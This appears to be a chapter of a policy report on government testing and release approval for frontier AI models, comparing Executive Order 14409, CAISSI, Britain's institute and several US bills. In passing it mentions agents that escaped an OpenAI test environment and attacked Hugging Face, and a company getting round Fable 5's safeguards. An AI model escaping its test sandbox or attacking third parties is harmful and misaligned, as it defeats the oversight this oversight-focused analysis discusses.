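A government could test frontier models itself instead of relying on insurers or private verifiers. Its testers could also receive developers' hazard reports and pass them to officials who can act on them.

Before 2026, some legislators wanted the government to test models itself. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill that would have banned the sale of any advanced AI system until it met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme. Under U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the programme would also have given Congress test data to base later rules on.

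### The centres in Washington and London

The US Commerce Department's testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023. It became CAISI in June 2025, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It has no statute of its own. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it exists because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, so a later secretary could presumably close it.

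Britain's AI Security Institute was also set up in 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests American developers' models by agreement with the companies and has no power to demand access to a model or block a release.

Both centres have prompted repairs to unreleased models, which shows that public testers can be useful without legal powers. But a developer can stop cooperating whenever it likes. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that Americans would never accept this for other products that could threaten their safety.

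### The June 2026 executive order

Until April 2026, the Trump administration mostly dismissed worries about AI and national security and tried to override state safety laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, the model that could find software flaws on its own. On 2 June the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for models with strong hacking skills. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure:

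1. A small group of national security officials develops a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks participating developers for access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
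4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before the general public.

Suppose Calder joined the scheme and handed over its model three weeks before the planned public release. If officials used all 30 days, even the trusted partners would not get the model until nine days after that release date. In return, federal experts would learn about a hazard that Calder might never have to report to California, and hospitals and software makers might get the model early enough to find and fix flaws in their systems.

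Unlike under the state laws, Calder couldn't tell in advance whether its model would count as covered, because the threshold is secret. The advantage of secrecy is that developers can't train their models on the test questions, and foreign governments don't learn which skills worry the NSA most.

The benchmark also covers only hacking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would presumably have scored well on it, but no one could have learned from their score that OpenAI's test environment had a way out.

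### Who decides on a release today

American developers don't formally need federal approval to release a model, but officials have already shut one down. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the government issued a directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 under export control law, which restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Sexton writes that the directive effectively suspended access to the model worldwide.

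The directive came after another company found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and told administration officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. It didn't follow from a systematic test or from a finding that the model was riskier than others. Sexton cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that traced the order to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why, or what Anthropic had changed to make the model safe.

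OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, but officials took no such action against it. Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon had broken down earlier in the year, and Sexton asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish the company. Without a published standard or stated reasons, Anthropic's customers couldn't rule that out, though the episode doesn't prove it.

Sexton concludes that the government already has a standing veto over which models reach the market. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly describes a licensing bill as putting the administration's current approach into law. The Fable 5 case only partly supports this, because officials suspended a model already in use rather than blocking a new one. But any developer that watched a competitor lose its product worldwide has a strong reason to consult the White House before a launch.

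A new law could weaken this power as well as formalise it. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the bill sets a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and would effectively leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now.

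Sexton worries most about arbitrary decisions, which could stop a safe model or let through a dangerous one from a favoured company. Hashim worries that officials will lack the power to stop a dangerous model. A statute that limits the grounds for intervening reduces the risk of arbitrary decisions but increases the risk that officials can't stop a dangerous model.

### The SAFE AI Act: government evaluators inside the company

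Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. By early December, three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

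Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company released it or deployed it internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

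Testing models before a company uses them internally would deal with one of the main gaps in the state laws, which require no public report on a model that stays in-house. It might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began during one of OpenAI's own tests. Much would depend on whether the evaluators also watched the company's experiments.

The draft would also let CAISSI limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISSI could use these powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research. To use them sensibly, it would need to know how much of a company's research is already done by AI. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October on a plan from the advocacy group ARI to make companies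 give the federal government this information.

Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could rely on this rule, but a hospital attacked by a criminal using Calder's model probably couldn't, because the model would have done what the criminal intended.

According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, six months after Illinois's mandatory audits begin. CAISSI would need some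 of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, but developers would release several generations of models in the meantime.

### The MONITOR Act: approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, he had argued for putting independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called this one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and wanted a law requiring every company to accept monitors.

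His bill would create a licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, but private verifiers would do the testing, as they would under the FRONTIER Act.

Requiring approval changes what happens when officials do nothing. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Calder could release its model on schedule unless the Commerce Secretary stepped in, whereas under a licensing law it would have to wait for approval. An overworked agency that can only block models will let some dangerous ones through. If developers need its approval, it will delay safe models as well as dangerous ones, or approve models it has barely examined. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly found that the pre-release check in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law constrains developers only as far as CAISSI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

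Private testers would take some of this work off the agency. But if developers choose and pay the testers, the official who signs the approval will rely on a report from someone with a reason to be lenient. A licence could then put the federal government's authority behind a weak assessment.

### What officials can do that private verifiers can't

Government testers can use classified information. Suppose Calder's model finds a flaw in the software that controls water pumps, and intelligence analysts know that a foreign military unit has spent a year looking for a way into those pumps. The analysts' knowledge makes the finding much more urgent. A private verifier might never learn about the foreign unit, or might wait months for its staff to get security clearances. Sexton expects private companies to have more trouble getting classified information than an agency would, and wants the intelligence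 agencies consulted no matter who does the testing.

This advantage comes with a conflict of interest. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a software flaw secret so they can use it against foreign targets, and the US government has a formal process for deciding when to do so. The hospitals and water utilities would want every flaw repaired. If Calder disclosed its finding only to the NSA, the agency might have a reason to leave a few of the flaws unrepaired. A duty to notify the software's makers as well would reduce this danger.

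Government testing could also speed up enforcement. Sexton objects that the FRONTIER Act delays enforcement because a verifier can only refer a dangerous model to the Commerce Secretary. An agency with the power to test and block models could stop a dangerous one the same day, although it would be judging its own evidence.

Finally, public testers don't depend on fees from the developers they test, unlike Gujarat's pollution auditors, who were paid by the factories they audited. CAISSI doesn't lose income if Calder dislikes its findings. But it will depend on developers' goodwill for access until a law gives it a right to test.

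### Money, staff and time

Sexton puts CAISSI's budget at $15 million and considers this too little to assess models systematically. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credit, so the whole budget would pay for the computing alone in about 37 such investigations. Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost of a high-assurance audit of one developer, and at $3 million a year, towards the low end of their estimate, auditing five developers would also take the whole budget.

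Sexton wants Congress to give CAISSI at least $100 million a year. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, called for the same sum, which was also in the original draft of the Great American AI Act. Divided among five developers, that would be $20 million each. Congress could easily afford this, or charge the developers for it. CAISSI's current budget is therefore a reason to spend more before giving it heavier duties, but only a weak reason to reject public testing.

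Hiring is harder to fix, because developers want to employ the same people who can draw out a model's hidden abilities, and can offer them shares that may be worth millions. Britain's institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a government may still struggle to hire enough testers to cover several companies at once.

The technology industry worries most about delay. Frontier models come out every few months, but Sexton notes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years to act. In June 2026, the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. Legislators can set a deadline, like the executive order's 30 days, but a deadline doesn't make a difficult test quicker. Evaluators who already work inside a company can start earlier, while the model is still in training.

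### Pressure from the White House

*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News on 8 November 2026, relied on unnamed sources to report that CAISSI staff were answering informally to a White House office after a recent request to do so. The story describes CAISSI as an independent division of the Commerce Department and notes concerns about its independence.

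Such contact can be reasonable, since a president needs to hear quickly about a model that could disable hospitals. The story doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. But an informal arrangement leaves few records, so if an adviser pressured a tester to clear one company's model or find fault with another's, outsiders might never know. The Fable 5 directive had already made such pressure easier to believe.

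A statute alone wouldn't solve the problem. The June draft described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) would have made the centre harder to abolish by putting it into law. But it wouldn't have made the centre much harder to influence, because the Commerce Secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure, would have appointed the director.

Private verifiers might provide some protection from politics, which Sexton counts among their advantages. A White House adviser can't easily order a private company to change its findings. But under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would license the verifiers through an Under Secretary and decide whether to act on their warnings, so political pressure could still affect the outcome.

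### When one agency sets and applies the standard

A different objection, from the Federation of American Scientists, is that the executive order has the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide whether a particular model meets it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outside expert is in a position to notice.

The federation wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres do long-term research for the government and already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with AI and computer security. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services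 for government use.

This would probably catch technical errors, though it would take some extra time. It would be less effective against political pressure, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which also funds several of these centres. An assessor that found fault with the NSA's benchmark would be criticising part of the organisation that pays it. The problem is milder than it is for private verifiers, because a research centre with a long-term contract risks less by giving one unwelcome answer than a verifier that needs a new contract every year.

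The federation also criticises how trusted partners are chosen. The government has published no criteria, so a rural hospital can't find out what it would have to do to qualify for early access to Calder's model. The federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, to consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency and publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

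### Who would do what

The executive order and the three bills divide the work differently.

| | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director, in secret | Government agencies, if the developer takes part | Nobody under the order, though officials have used export controls |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | No binding federal safety standard | Private verifiers | The federal government |
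| MONITOR Act | Federal officials, who decide what earns approval | Private verifiers | The federal government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |

Safety advocates agree most strongly on who should set the standard. In a letter to Senate leaders in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked for binding standards written by the government rather than by AI companies. They also wanted audits to be compulsory and independent, but didn't insist that officials carry them out. This position makes sense because deciding how much danger the public should accept is a political choice, while finding out what a model can do is technical work that officials or a well-supervised private body could handle.

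The White House doesn't plan to do all the testing itself. Its accord with six companies relies on outside auditors. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

If a government agency tests the models, someone outside it has to check its work, whereas officials can check the work of private testers. A research centre could repeat some of CAISSI's tests, and so could Britain's institute if the developer agreed. Congress's auditors could examine whether CAISSI treated companies equally. None of them could do much without the right to see classified results.

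The power to stop a release is the hardest to give to anyone but the government, because a private company could use it to shut down a client's competitor. Sexton would limit this power by making each decision temporary and as reversible as possible, and by letting the public see how officials reached it. If officials had been required to explain why they suspended Fable 5, Anthropic could have responded to their reasons, and outsiders could have asked whether the same reasons applied to GPT-5.5.
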